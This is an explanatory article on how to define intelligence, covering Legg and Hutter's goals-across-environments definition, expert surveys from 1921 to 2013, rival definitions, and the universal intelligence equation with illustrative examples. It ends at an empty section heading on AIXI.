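# Intelligence as the capacity to reach goals across varied circumstances

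## The definition and the terms it uses

On one influential definition, intelligence is the capacity to accomplish goals in many different circumstances by reasoning abstractly, planning, manipulating symbols, learning and coping with change. Intelligence in this sense is a matter of degree, and animals and machines can have it as well as people. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter stated the idea more briefly, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it as an equation. Experts still disagree about what the word should mean. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) treats Legg and Hutter's approach as one of six candidates for a definition that would cover both people and machines.

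The longer definition covers both the result, reaching goals in many circumstances, and the means of achieving it. The means matter because people can reach goals without using intelligence. A lottery winner, for example, reaches a goal that most people share, but does so through luck.

### Agents, goals and capacity

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, describe a loop in which an agent's actions affect what it senses next. They don't require an agent to have a body, so a program that reads and edits files on a server can qualify as one. The agent's circumstance, or environment, is the situation it acts in, including what it can observe and what its actions lead to. A familiar kitchen and a stranger's kitchen are two different circumstances, even if someone cooks the same meal in both.

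A goal is an outcome by which an observer scores an agent's success, whether or not the agent cares about it. This convention lets an observer score a pocket calculator and a child on the same scale, but it has a drawback, which Chen illustrates with a puzzle game. A program plays for points because its designers built it to, while a person may give up some points for a more enjoyable game. Their scores then reflect different aims as well as different abilities.

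The word "capacity" in the definition refers to what an agent can do at its best, as opposed to what it usually does. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, likewise define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully", a wording reproduced in the online reference ps-wiki. A bored pupil who leaves half an exam blank has shown the examiner very little about that maximum. A high score, barring luck or leaked answers, demonstrates the capacity, but a low score may only mean that the tester failed to draw out the agent's best. The same is true of testing a crow that isn't hungry or a program with unclear instructions.

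A skill is narrower than this capacity, because it is the ability to do one kind of task well, whatever it took to acquire. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Boring described army surgeons who were competent, and whose value nobody questioned, but who had scored low on the army's intelligence tests. He explained this by saying that they had probably become competent relatively late. Two surgeons can be equally good at surgery but differ a good deal in how readily they would have become good at something else.

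### The five skills in everyday terms

Abstract reasoning means finding and applying a rule that does not depend on the particular objects it was learned from. For example, someone might discover that turning a jam jar's lid left loosens it, then try turning a garden tap left. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions in advance by working out what each would lead to. A cook might decide to start the potatoes before the fish so that both are ready at seven.

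Symbol manipulation is the transformation of expressions by rules that depend on their form. In column addition, for example, the rule for carrying a one is the same whether the digits count euros or sheep, and a child can follow it without knowing which. Learning is a lasting change in what an agent can do that comes from experience or instruction, as when a driver takes a wrong turn on the first day of a new job and the correct one from then on.

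Robustness is how well an agent keeps succeeding when conditions differ from those it is used to. For example, two commuters always take the same train, and one morning the railway cancels it. One works out a bus route and arrives twenty minutes late, while the other goes home. Their commutes had been identical until then, so watching them would not have shown which commuter was more robust.

Robustness describes how reliably an agent succeeds as circumstances change, whereas the other items on the list (reasoning, planning, symbol manipulation and learning) are things the agent does. The commuter on the bus was robust because she could plan, but an agent might also be robust for reasons unrelated to thought, such as having a thick shell.

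### A calculator, a chess program, a crow and a ten-year-old

Suppose an examiner scores four agents between 0 and 1 in five circumstances and takes the plain average. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | Long division | Chess | Finding food outdoors | Opening an unfamiliar latch | Running a spoken errand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
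| Chess program | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Crow | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Ten-year-old | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

The chess program easily beats the child at chess but ranks far below her overall, because a perfect score in one column has a limited effect on an average over five. Chen makes the same point with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of chess and Go but could do nothing else. The child is best in only two of the five columns, but she ranks first because of her generality, meaning how evenly her success is spread across them.

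Each agent gets a number because the last column has no natural cutoff between the intelligent and the rest. A biological argument also supports placing the crow and the child on a single scale. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that people differ from other animals in how much information they can process and share among systems such as memory and attention, and that explaining the gap requires no special human faculty. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Piantadosi adds that other species can handle only a few symbols at best, while people manage whole languages. Theirs is one position in a debate that goes back to Darwin, and a difference of degree can still be very large.

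The calculator's 0.20 is harder to defend. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Pei Wang agreed that intelligence is a matter of degree but denied that conventional computer systems have any. He observed that most people do not call a sorting or arithmetic program intelligent. The means half of the definition partly supports his view. A calculator manipulates symbols, but it doesn't plan or learn, and it fails when the form of the question changes. Its degree of intelligence is then very low but not zero, and people round it down in ordinary speech, much as they call a gentle slope "flat".

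A more serious weakness of the table is that any ranking by success across circumstances depends on which circumstances are included and how much weight each one gets, and the informal definition specifies neither. If the examiner gives chess four times the weight of any other circumstance, the weighted averages become 0.50 for the chess program and 0.44 for the child, even though neither agent has changed.

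### Two claims

The definition makes two claims that need separate tests. One is that intelligence is success across circumstances, reached by the means listed. Chen rejects this, arguing that successful adaptation is a result of intelligence and so shouldn't be used to define it. Wang leaves success out for a different reason. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources", meaning that it either lacks a perfect procedure for the problem or lacks the time to run it. By adaptation he means the attempt to adapt, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past has behaved intelligently even if it fails because the future turns out to be different.

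A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in Wang's definition, which would bring it closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. The gap between Wang's definition and one based on success may be smaller than it looks. Under the heading *Intelligent System* in his online book, Wang writes of a system's ability "to achieve its goals" under the same shortages. Bad luck also has less effect on success measured across many circumstances than on success on one occasion, so a single failure counts little against a sensible agent.

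The second claim is that robustness and the ability to work with knowledge matter more than the amount of knowledge stored. Suppose one traveller carries a phrasebook of ten thousand sentences, and another knows eight hundred words and the grammar. The first does better as long as every conversation is in the book, but when a waiter asks something the book leaves out, the second can still put together an answer. Someone could accept that intelligence is success across circumstances and still suspect that enough stored knowledge would produce it, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

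How far the second claim holds must also depend on how much the world varies. Wang notes that in a fairly static environment, a fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in machines, is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence. A test with only familiar questions would therefore favour a fixed ability. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither a fixed ability nor intelligence works. Intelligence has the advantage when things change, but not too fast or too radically.

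### How to judge a definition

Experiments can show which agents succeed in which circumstances, but they cannot by themselves settle whether to call that success "intelligence". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in 1950 with the word "probability". He described the task as replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that science can use. The replacement should be judged by whether it is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals. He thought it made no good sense to ask whether it was right or wrong, because the vague original gives no clear-cut answer to check it against. Wang applied Carnap's four criteria for a satisfactory replacement to intelligence, and Chen adopted them from Wang.

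First, the new concept should be similar to the old one. It should fit most of the cases in which people already use the word, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. In his example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals, but the zoologists' replacement excludes them and is more useful to biology. Wang argues that a definition of intelligence should not exclude the average human being, because it would then define something else, or rely on features only humans have, because that would rule out animals and machines in advance. Chen's deliberately absurd definition of intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres is exact, simple and easy to measure, but fails on similarity alone.

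Exactness means that the rules for using the word leave little room for dispute, so Wang warns against defining intelligence through other vague words such as "thinking" or "cognition". Chen also wants the words in a definition to mean the same thing for people and machines, and gives "memory" as an example of one that doesn't, since one can add memory to a computer.

A fruitful concept is one that appears in many general laws, as temperature does in physics. To judge in advance whether a concept will be fruitful, Chen asks whether it is practical to test for the property and whether an agent that does better in the test also does better outside it. Wang, who builds AI systems, asks whether the definition helps a designer decide what to build. The last criterion is simplicity, which Carnap used mainly to choose between concepts that were about equally fruitful.

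These demands conflict. Wang describes the final choice as a kind of weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively, so two researchers can agree on every strength and weakness of each definition and still prefer different ones.

Chen places Legg and Hutter's wording in a family of definitions that treat intelligence as adaptation to varied environments, and rates this family highly for simplicity but objects that it includes too much. Some viruses infect several host species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and high pressure. Adding a list of means to the definition, such as reasoning and planning, excludes these cases, because tardigrades don't survive the cold by reasoning. The list also answers a thought experiment that Chen uses against definitions based on problem solving, in which an ordinary man inside a robot of superhuman strength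 and precision can solve new problems without being any cleverer. The robot's strength doesn't make him more intelligent under the amended definition, which counts only success achieved by the listed means.

But "reasoning abstractly" is close to the sort of phrase Wang warned about. The longer definition improves on similarity but is less exact, and that trade-off is reasonable only if experimenters can specify each skill through tasks that people, animals and programs can all attempt. Chen also objects on grounds of fruitfulness, because nobody can list every environment, so any test uses a sample that may be biased. The fourfold weight on chess was a small example of such bias.

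### The main rivals

Some writers define intelligence by a list of abilities. "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", as quoted in Ross Dawson's *Humans + AI*, lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas and learning. Ma and Narayanan list motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They count an agent that has all four as intelligent, which leaves open how to rank two agents that each have three.

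Boring started with a much narrower definition, "Intelligence is what the tests test." Psychologists had found that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and he wanted a name for whatever the tests had in common until observation allowed a broader meaning. He compared this common factor to power in physics (the work done in a given time) and a special ability to a machine that puts the power to a particular use. His definition does well on exactness because scores are easy to obtain, but badly on similarity because it doesn't cover anyone who can't sit the test, including infants and crows. Boring accepted this for animals. He wrote that a maze or puzzle box measures a special ability along with the common factor, and that it counts as an intelligence test only if correlations show that it belongs with the others.

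François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires new skills. Chen objects that, by this definition, people become less intelligent as they grow up if children learn better than adults, as many studies report. Chen also asks how to rank a student who starts fast and stalls near the end against one who starts slowly and finishes strongly.

Chen himself favours prediction, and defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Many neuroscientists and philosophers regard the brain as a device for predicting what comes next and correcting its errors, and AI models also predict well. Chen includes benefit because prediction alone would make a weather forecasting system intelligent, and would give equal credit to two people who foresee rain when only one takes an umbrella. He divides prediction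 into a slow kind, which simulates consequences without any outside trigger, and a fast kind, which recognises a pattern and responds, as when someone jumps clear of a truck. Benefiting from a prediction also requires the ability to think up possible actions and judge how good each resulting state would be.

Because Chen's definition includes benefit, it is close to defining intelligence as success at goals. He adds the condition that the success must follow from the agent's own forecast, which excludes the lottery winner and the tardigrade without a list of skills. This condition makes testing harder, because an examiner has to find out what the agent expected as well as what it achieved. Chen also grants high intelligence to someone who thinks up many courses of action but predicts their outcomes badly, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate predictions.

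## Surveys of what people mean by intelligence

Researchers can check Carnap's first criterion, similarity to ordinary use, by asking people what they mean by "intelligence". Psychologists have done this since 1921. Some asked a few specialists open questions, while others sent checklists to hundreds of academics or questioned commuters at a railway station. Nearly everyone they asked counted reasoning and learning as part of intelligence. Respondents disagreed more about whether stored knowledge counts, and few experts mentioned pursuing goals.

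### The symposia of 1921 and 1986

In 1921, the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they thought intelligence was, how best to measure it and what research should come next. *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) quotes two of the fourteen who replied. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and Rudolf Pintner as the "ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life". Abstract thinking is one of the means in the longer definition, while adapting to new situations is close to its result. Someone who is good at abstract thinking may still adapt poorly to an unexpected change, such as a cancelled train.

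Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, find that the fourteen replies as a whole stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to one's environment. Two years later, Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. Sternberg and Kaufman call this definition "empty and circular" and say it captures almost none of the views Western psychologists have held.

Sixty-five years later, Sternberg (1986) and his fellow psychologist Douglas Detterman put the same questions to two dozen experts. Learning, adaptation, reasoning and problem solving were again prominent. The newer contributors paid more attention to metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking, and to how culture affects what counts as intelligent. They also wrote more about knowledge and how it interacts with mental processes. That interaction complicates the claim that working with knowledge matters more than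 having it. For example, diagnosing an illness takes both reasoning and medical facts, so a doctor's reasoning is hard to assess separately from what she knows.

In 1996, a task force of the American Psychological Association noted that two dozen theorists, when asked to define intelligence, had given two dozen somewhat different definitions. The definitions may differ less than this suggests. Sternberg argues in *Human Intelligence* that the usual ones share the idea of learning new concepts, forming judgments with them and using them to solve problems. Still, we can't tell from either symposium how widely psychologists held any of these views, because the editors chose the contributors. Each contributor also wrote about whatever seemed worth saying, so someone who left out planning had not necessarily rejected it.

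### Shoppers, commuters and professors

*People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) reports three experiments that Sternberg and his colleagues published in a journal the following year. They first approached people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains, and asked them to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and laypeople then rated the behaviours, including on how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person.

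The researchers sorted the behaviours using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. The laypeople's ratings formed three groups: practical problem solving, which included reasoning logically and seeing all sides of a problem; verbal ability, which included speaking clearly and conversing well; and social competence, which included admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. The experts' ratings formed similar groups.

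The everyday concept is therefore broader than the definition. Both include reasoning well, but under the definition, accepting others as they are counts only when it helps someone reach a goal. Carnap would have allowed a scientific concept to leave this out if the narrower concept were more useful.

In another respect, ordinary usage supports the definition well. Sternberg's participants seemed to judge both themselves and others by how closely they resembled an imagined ideal, or prototype. Resemblance comes in degrees, so a concept of this kind needs no cutoff. The laypeople also took an IQ test, and those whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal tended to score higher.

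For his 1985 study, Sternberg sent lists of behaviours to 200 professors in each of art, business, philosophy and physics. Response rates ranged from 32.5% to 42.5%, and 30 residents of New Haven also took part. Participants rated each behaviour from 1 to 9 for how characteristic it was of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Members of the same group agreed closely in their ratings. All the groups except the philosophers treated intelligence as closer to wisdom than either was to creativity. However, each group had its own list, so the ideals that the physicists agreed on may have been rather different from the art professors'.

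### What 661 American experts counted as important

A checklist makes omissions easier to interpret, because everyone has to consider the same items. For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (1987), Snyderman and Rothman mailed a questionnaire to 1,020 social scientists and educators in September 1984. They drew names at random from the directories of American scholarly organisations, taking more from organisations whose members knew most about testing. They received 661 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 65%. They also telephoned 40 people who had not replied. Most had been too busy, and on the questions that enough of them answered, their opinions did not differ significantly from those of the people who had replied.

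One question was whether psychologists and educators agree about which kinds of behaviour to call intelligent. About 53% of the experts answered yes and 39.5% answered no. In the next question, respondents ticked all of the thirteen descriptions that they considered important elements of intelligence. They then identified which of the elements they had ticked they thought the common intelligence tests failed to measure adequately.

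| Rank | Element | Ticked as important (%) | Of those, said tests measure it inadequately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract thinking or reasoning | 99.3 | 19.9 |
| 2 | Problem solving | 97.7 | 27.3 |
| 3 | Capacity to acquire knowledge | 96.0 | 42.2 |
| 4 | Memory | 80.5 | 12.7 |
| 5 | Adapting to the environment | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| 6 | Mental speed | 71.7 | 12.8 |
| 7 | Competence in language | 71.0 | 14.0 |
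| 8 | Competence in mathematics | 67.9 | 12.1 |
| 9 | General knowledge | 62.4 | 10.7 |
| 10 | Creativity | 59.6 | 88.3 |
| 11 | Sharpness of the senses | 24.4 | 57.7 |
| 12 | Goal-directedness | 24.0 | 64.1 |
| 13 | Motivation to achieve | 18.9 | 71.7 |

The top three rows support the definition's emphasis on abstract reasoning and learning. Adaptation, the item closest to coping with change, also has a clear majority, though it trails abstract reasoning by 22 points.

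The rows on knowledge partly support the second claim. Almost every expert ticked the capacity to acquire knowledge, while only 62.4% ticked general knowledge. But that is still a majority, and four experts in five ticked memory, so most of them regarded some form of storage as part of intelligence. The percentages also show only how many experts included an element, not how much weight they gave it, so an element that almost all of them ticked could still be a minor one.

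Fewer than a quarter of the experts ticked goal-directedness, though reaching goals is the core of the definition. The same list included achievement motivation, so they may have taken the term to mean a character trait such as determination. An unambitious person can still have a great capacity to reach goals in the definition's sense. The low vote doesn't support putting goals at the centre, but if the experts did read the term as a character trait, it doesn't count against the definition either.

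Planning and symbol manipulation were not on the list, although linguistic and mathematical competence both involve symbols. Respondents could add missing elements, but no single addition came from more than 2% of them. Few experts therefore thought planning needed its own entry, perhaps because they considered it part of problem solving.

The right-hand column shows that only about one in ten of the experts who valued general knowledge thought tests measured it inadequately, but 42% of those who valued the capacity to acquire knowledge thought tests measured that inadequately. In their view, the tests of the day were better at measuring what someone knew than how readily that person could learn.

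Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013), in *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence*, repeated the exercise online with ratings on a nine-point scale, which show differences in importance that ticks cannot. Reasoning, abstract thinking and problem solving were among the items experts rated highest. "The use of knowledge" ranked above "knowledge", which came near the bottom, close to sensory acuity. These ratings support the second claim more directly than the 1984 ticks do, but the sample is weaker. Of 1,237 people invited, 228 took part and only 70 finished the questionnaire. Some people refused because they distrusted the questions or the choice of experts. The respondents also split almost evenly on whether "intelligence" and "cognitive ability" mean different things.

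### The 1994 statement

In December 1994, the *Wall Street Journal* published "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a signed list of 25 conclusions drafted by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. It appeared during the public argument over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class in the United States. The signatories defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning. They described it as a broad ability to make sense of one's surroundings and work out what to do, "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts".

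Of the expert statements discussed here, this one is closest to the longer definition. It includes planning, which the 1984 checklist left out, and it distinguishes intelligence from book learning, which brings it close to the second claim. It does not mention goals, although working out what to do implies having some.

Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the statement, and 52 did. By her later account, 48 others replied but declined. A few said the statement did not represent the mainstream, others said they did not know whether it did, and most gave other reasons. One signatory, the psychologist Paul Meehl, considered verbal definitions problematic because experts rarely agree on them (Lubinski, 2004).

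The numbers are weaker evidence of what researchers thought of the definition than they seem, because researchers had to accept or refuse the whole text, which also dealt with heredity and average IQ differences between racial groups. Someone could have agreed with the opening definition but declined to sign because of what followed, or signed despite doubts about its wording.

### Seventy definitions and a vote on machines

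Legg and Hutter collected published definitions of intelligence instead of questioning people. By 2007, they had some 70 from reference works, professional groups, psychologists and AI researchers. They picked out three recurring features: intelligence is a property an agent has as it interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different objectives and environments. They combined these features in the short definition that they later turned into a formula.

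Goals are much more prominent here than in the 1984 survey. One reason may be that people who write a definition want to say what intelligence is for, while people filling in a checklist look for its components. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, included both in his 1975 definition, which an EBSCO reference article gives as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment.

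The collection is also less neutral than a vote, because Legg and Hutter were looking for a definition they could express mathematically. Someone else reading the same 70 definitions might have put abstract thought or learning first. Legg and Hutter left reasoning and learning out of their short definition because they thought an agent would need such abilities anyway to succeed in a wide range of circumstances. Surveying definitions can't establish whether agents do need them.

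In 2018, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis published the first results of a survey that asked professionals from several sectors how much they agreed with existing definitions of human and machine intelligence. Among the definitions of machine intelligence, respondents agreed most with Wang's, which does not include success. The result therefore gives mixed support to a definition based on success.

### A Taiwanese comparison

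The American surveys show only what Americans mean by intelligence. Sternberg warned in 1985 that the agreement he had found was limited to one culture. He and Shih-ying Yang later studied conceptions of intelligence among Taiwanese Chinese people and found five groups of attributes, compared with three in the American laypeople's ratings. Sternberg and Kaufman compare the two results. The first Taiwanese group is a general cognitive ability, much like the one Western tests try to measure. The others are understanding other people, understanding oneself, knowing when to display one's intelligence and knowing when to hide it.

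Both populations counted reasoning as part of intelligence, and both also included much of social life. Keeping quiet about one's cleverness does not look like abstract thought, but it helps a person get what she wants in many meetings and families, so the definition can cover it by including those situations among the circumstances. On this reading, the cultures disagree about which circumstances to count and how heavily, much as the examiner had to choose how much weight to give chess.

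That choice can change who ranks highest. Sternberg suggests that tests designed outside the West might rank people differently than the familiar ones do. He applies the same idea to animals, noting that people usually judge dogs by skills that people value. He writes that some other species might rank above humans if the standard were biological adaptation.

### Ranking people and judging machines

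Some critics object to the word "intelligence". In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the idea of measurable intelligence has been tied to attempts to rank people, including by race, and that anyone who calls software intelligent inherits that history. The 1994 statement gives their argument some support. It compared the average IQs of racial groups, and Microsoft researchers borrowed its definition of intelligence in 2023 when they assessed an early version of the AI model GPT-4.

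The definition of intelligence as success across circumstances is open to this charge because it gives every agent a degree of intelligence, and degrees can be ranked. A defender can reply that a property can be real even if people have misused it. Nineteenth-century anatomists ranked people by skull volume, which is a real property. But skull volume doesn't depend on who measures it, while an average over circumstances depends on which circumstances someone chooses. The Taiwanese results make that part of the objection harder to dismiss. An examiner can partly address it by publishing the separate scores along with the average.

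Bender's second objection concerns machines. In 2021, she, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues popularised the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. On this view, fluent output encourages people to call something "intelligent" when it lacks what they normally mean by the word.

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen defend the opposite view in a *Nature* commentary, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises. They argue that "by reasonable standards" some present AI systems are generally intelligent. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that they think companies often set the bar too high by demanding perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands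 of an individual person. They take the parrot objection to imply that language models must fail on truly new problems. If so, experiments can test it, and how people talk becomes less important.

The four also hold that speed and efficiency may result from general intelligence but are not part of its definition. This puts them at odds with the experts surveyed in 1984, 71.7% of whom ticked mental speed. A useful definition may differ from common usage, but the four then have to defend their standard on grounds other than similarity.

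Mitchell has more recently criticized the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which people commonly use for AI that matches human abilities across most mental tasks. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper she wrote with fifteen others, argues that the term's meaning is highly contested and that using it as a shared goal creates an "illusion of consensus". Two laboratories can both announce that they are building AGI and have different systems in mind. The checklist results raise a similar worry, since the 99.3% of experts who ticked "abstract thinking or reasoning" may not all have meant the same thing by it.

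The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, saying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because different kinds of problems call for different abilities. In the same article, the psychologist Gary Lupyan separates intelligence from accumulated knowledge. Schoolchildren now pass calculus courses that would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but he does not infer that they are more intelligent, because humans have since gathered more knowledge and changed what they teach. Surveys can support Lupyan's distinction, since ordinary speakers already make it, but they cannot refute Gopnik's claim because it is about what exists.

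Sternberg (2012), in *The Concept of intelligence*, writes that in one sense everyone knows what intelligence is, and in another no one does. Snyderman and Rothman held that a consensus does not settle questions of fact. Rindermann and colleagues gave expert majorities more credit, as one indicator of the truth, but accepted that a single empirical study could be enough to reject them. A whole trade can agree on a name and still be wrong about what it names. People carved and sold jade for centuries before a nineteenth-century chemist found that the name covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Asking more jewellers would not have revealed this. Similarly, experts can agree almost unanimously that reasoning and learning belong to intelligence without knowing whether the people who reason best also learn best.

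## The formal theory of success across environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this definition into an equation that gives each agent a number between 0 and 1. Surveys of the abilities people associate with intelligence don't provide such an exact definition. The equation doesn't include reasoning, learning or planning, so we can ask whether an agent needs them to score well rather than assume it does. But nobody can calculate the number exactly, and the ranking of agents depends on a choice that the theory leaves open.

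### Actions, observations and rewards

In the theory, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent is defined as any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so the agent can be a program or a person pressing keys on a keyboard.

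Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the goal because a program, like a dog, may not understand an explanation of the task. They borrowed this method from animal trainers, who reward the right behaviour and let the animal work out what earned the treat. A known drawback is that an animal that fails may have been unable to do the task or may never have discovered what the task was.

Their first example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether the toss will produce zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two wins 81% of the rounds, and a player who keeps track of the results will eventually switch to guessing two.

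An agent's value in one environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect, but which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, and the second doesn't overtake it until after round 640. A common solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay. At 5%, though, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead than that. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

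### Why some environments must count for more

The theory covers every environment of this kind that is computable, meaning a computer program could calculate its probabilities. A fair coin qualifies because a program can calculate the odds, even though it can't predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter wanted the widest possible range because they regard flexibility as one of the main differences between people and specialised machines. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

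There are infinitely many computable environments, so if they shared a finite total weight equally, each would get zero. Equal weights would cause trouble even on a finite list, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It holds, roughly, that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.

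Learning gives an agent no advantage unless some possible worlds are given more weight than others. For example, if a player sees one coin toss and has to guess the next, there are four possible worlds: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. The rule "same again" is right in the first and last, the rule "the opposite" is right in the middle two, and every other rule is also right in two of the four. Longer sequences don't help, because for each world in which a pattern continues, there is another that is identical up to that point but in which the pattern breaks.

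Critics such as Bruce Edmonds have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. They concede that some other theorem might limit what a computable agent can score. They add that if people scored above such a limit, it would prove that something in human thought is beyond any computer.

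Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter infer that using the razor well is part of being intelligent, so agents that do this should score higher on average in a measure of intelligence.

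Intelligence can only mean success on average, because a sensible inference sometimes ends badly. In one example, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and hands one over each time a player answers "yes". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will answer "yes" again, not knowing that this answer will get him shot.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments. The disagreement is serious because the no-free-lunch theorem shows only that some environments must count for more, not which ones.

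### The equation and a worked example

Applying the razor requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero over and over. A long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because the shortest way to specify it is usually to write it out. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, which is therefore 2 to the power of −K. This weight is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit.

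The whole measure is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, Σ means adding up over all environments, and Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. An extremely complex environment is still very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. A generalist scores 0.5 in each, while a specialist scores 1 in the 6-bit environment and 0 in the other two.

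| | Coin game (2 bits) | Maze (4 bits) | Board game (6 bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | |
| Generalist: weight × V | 0.125 | 0.0313 | 0.0078 | 0.164 |
| Specialist: weight × V | 0 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.016 |

The generalist scores about ten times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time. A learner that remembers two rounds does better still, because it can succeed in an environment that gives reward only when the agent alternates between "up" and "down".

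Another of their environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every round. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next round gives a large one, so climbing and sliding together yield over five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from its random moves, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

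The equation thus gives a reason for including learning and planning in the longer definition, since agents that can learn and plan collect more reward. But the argument covers only these simple agents. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher. They also don't know how well a human would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

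### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The theory therefore needs a reference machine, one particular universal computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. On a different reference machine, the board game might take 2 bits and the coin game 6. The generalist would still score 0.164, but the specialist would now score 0.25 and rank first, though neither agent has changed. A designer could make such a machine by building the rules of the board game into one short instruction, much as a calculator has a single key for square roots.

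A theorem limits how much complexity can depend on the choice of machine. Any universal computer can simulate any other by using a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the complexity of anything. A thousand extra bits hardly matter for a string whose complexity is a billion bits. But complexity is an exponent in the equation, so the four-bit changes in the example multiplied one weight by sixteen and divided another by sixteen.

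Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the machine. The choice of programming language can therefore favour a specialist, just as giving chess extra weight did in the comparison of the chess program and the child. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and judged that their basic learners kept roughly the same order under natural choices of machine.

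### AIXI and its bad priors

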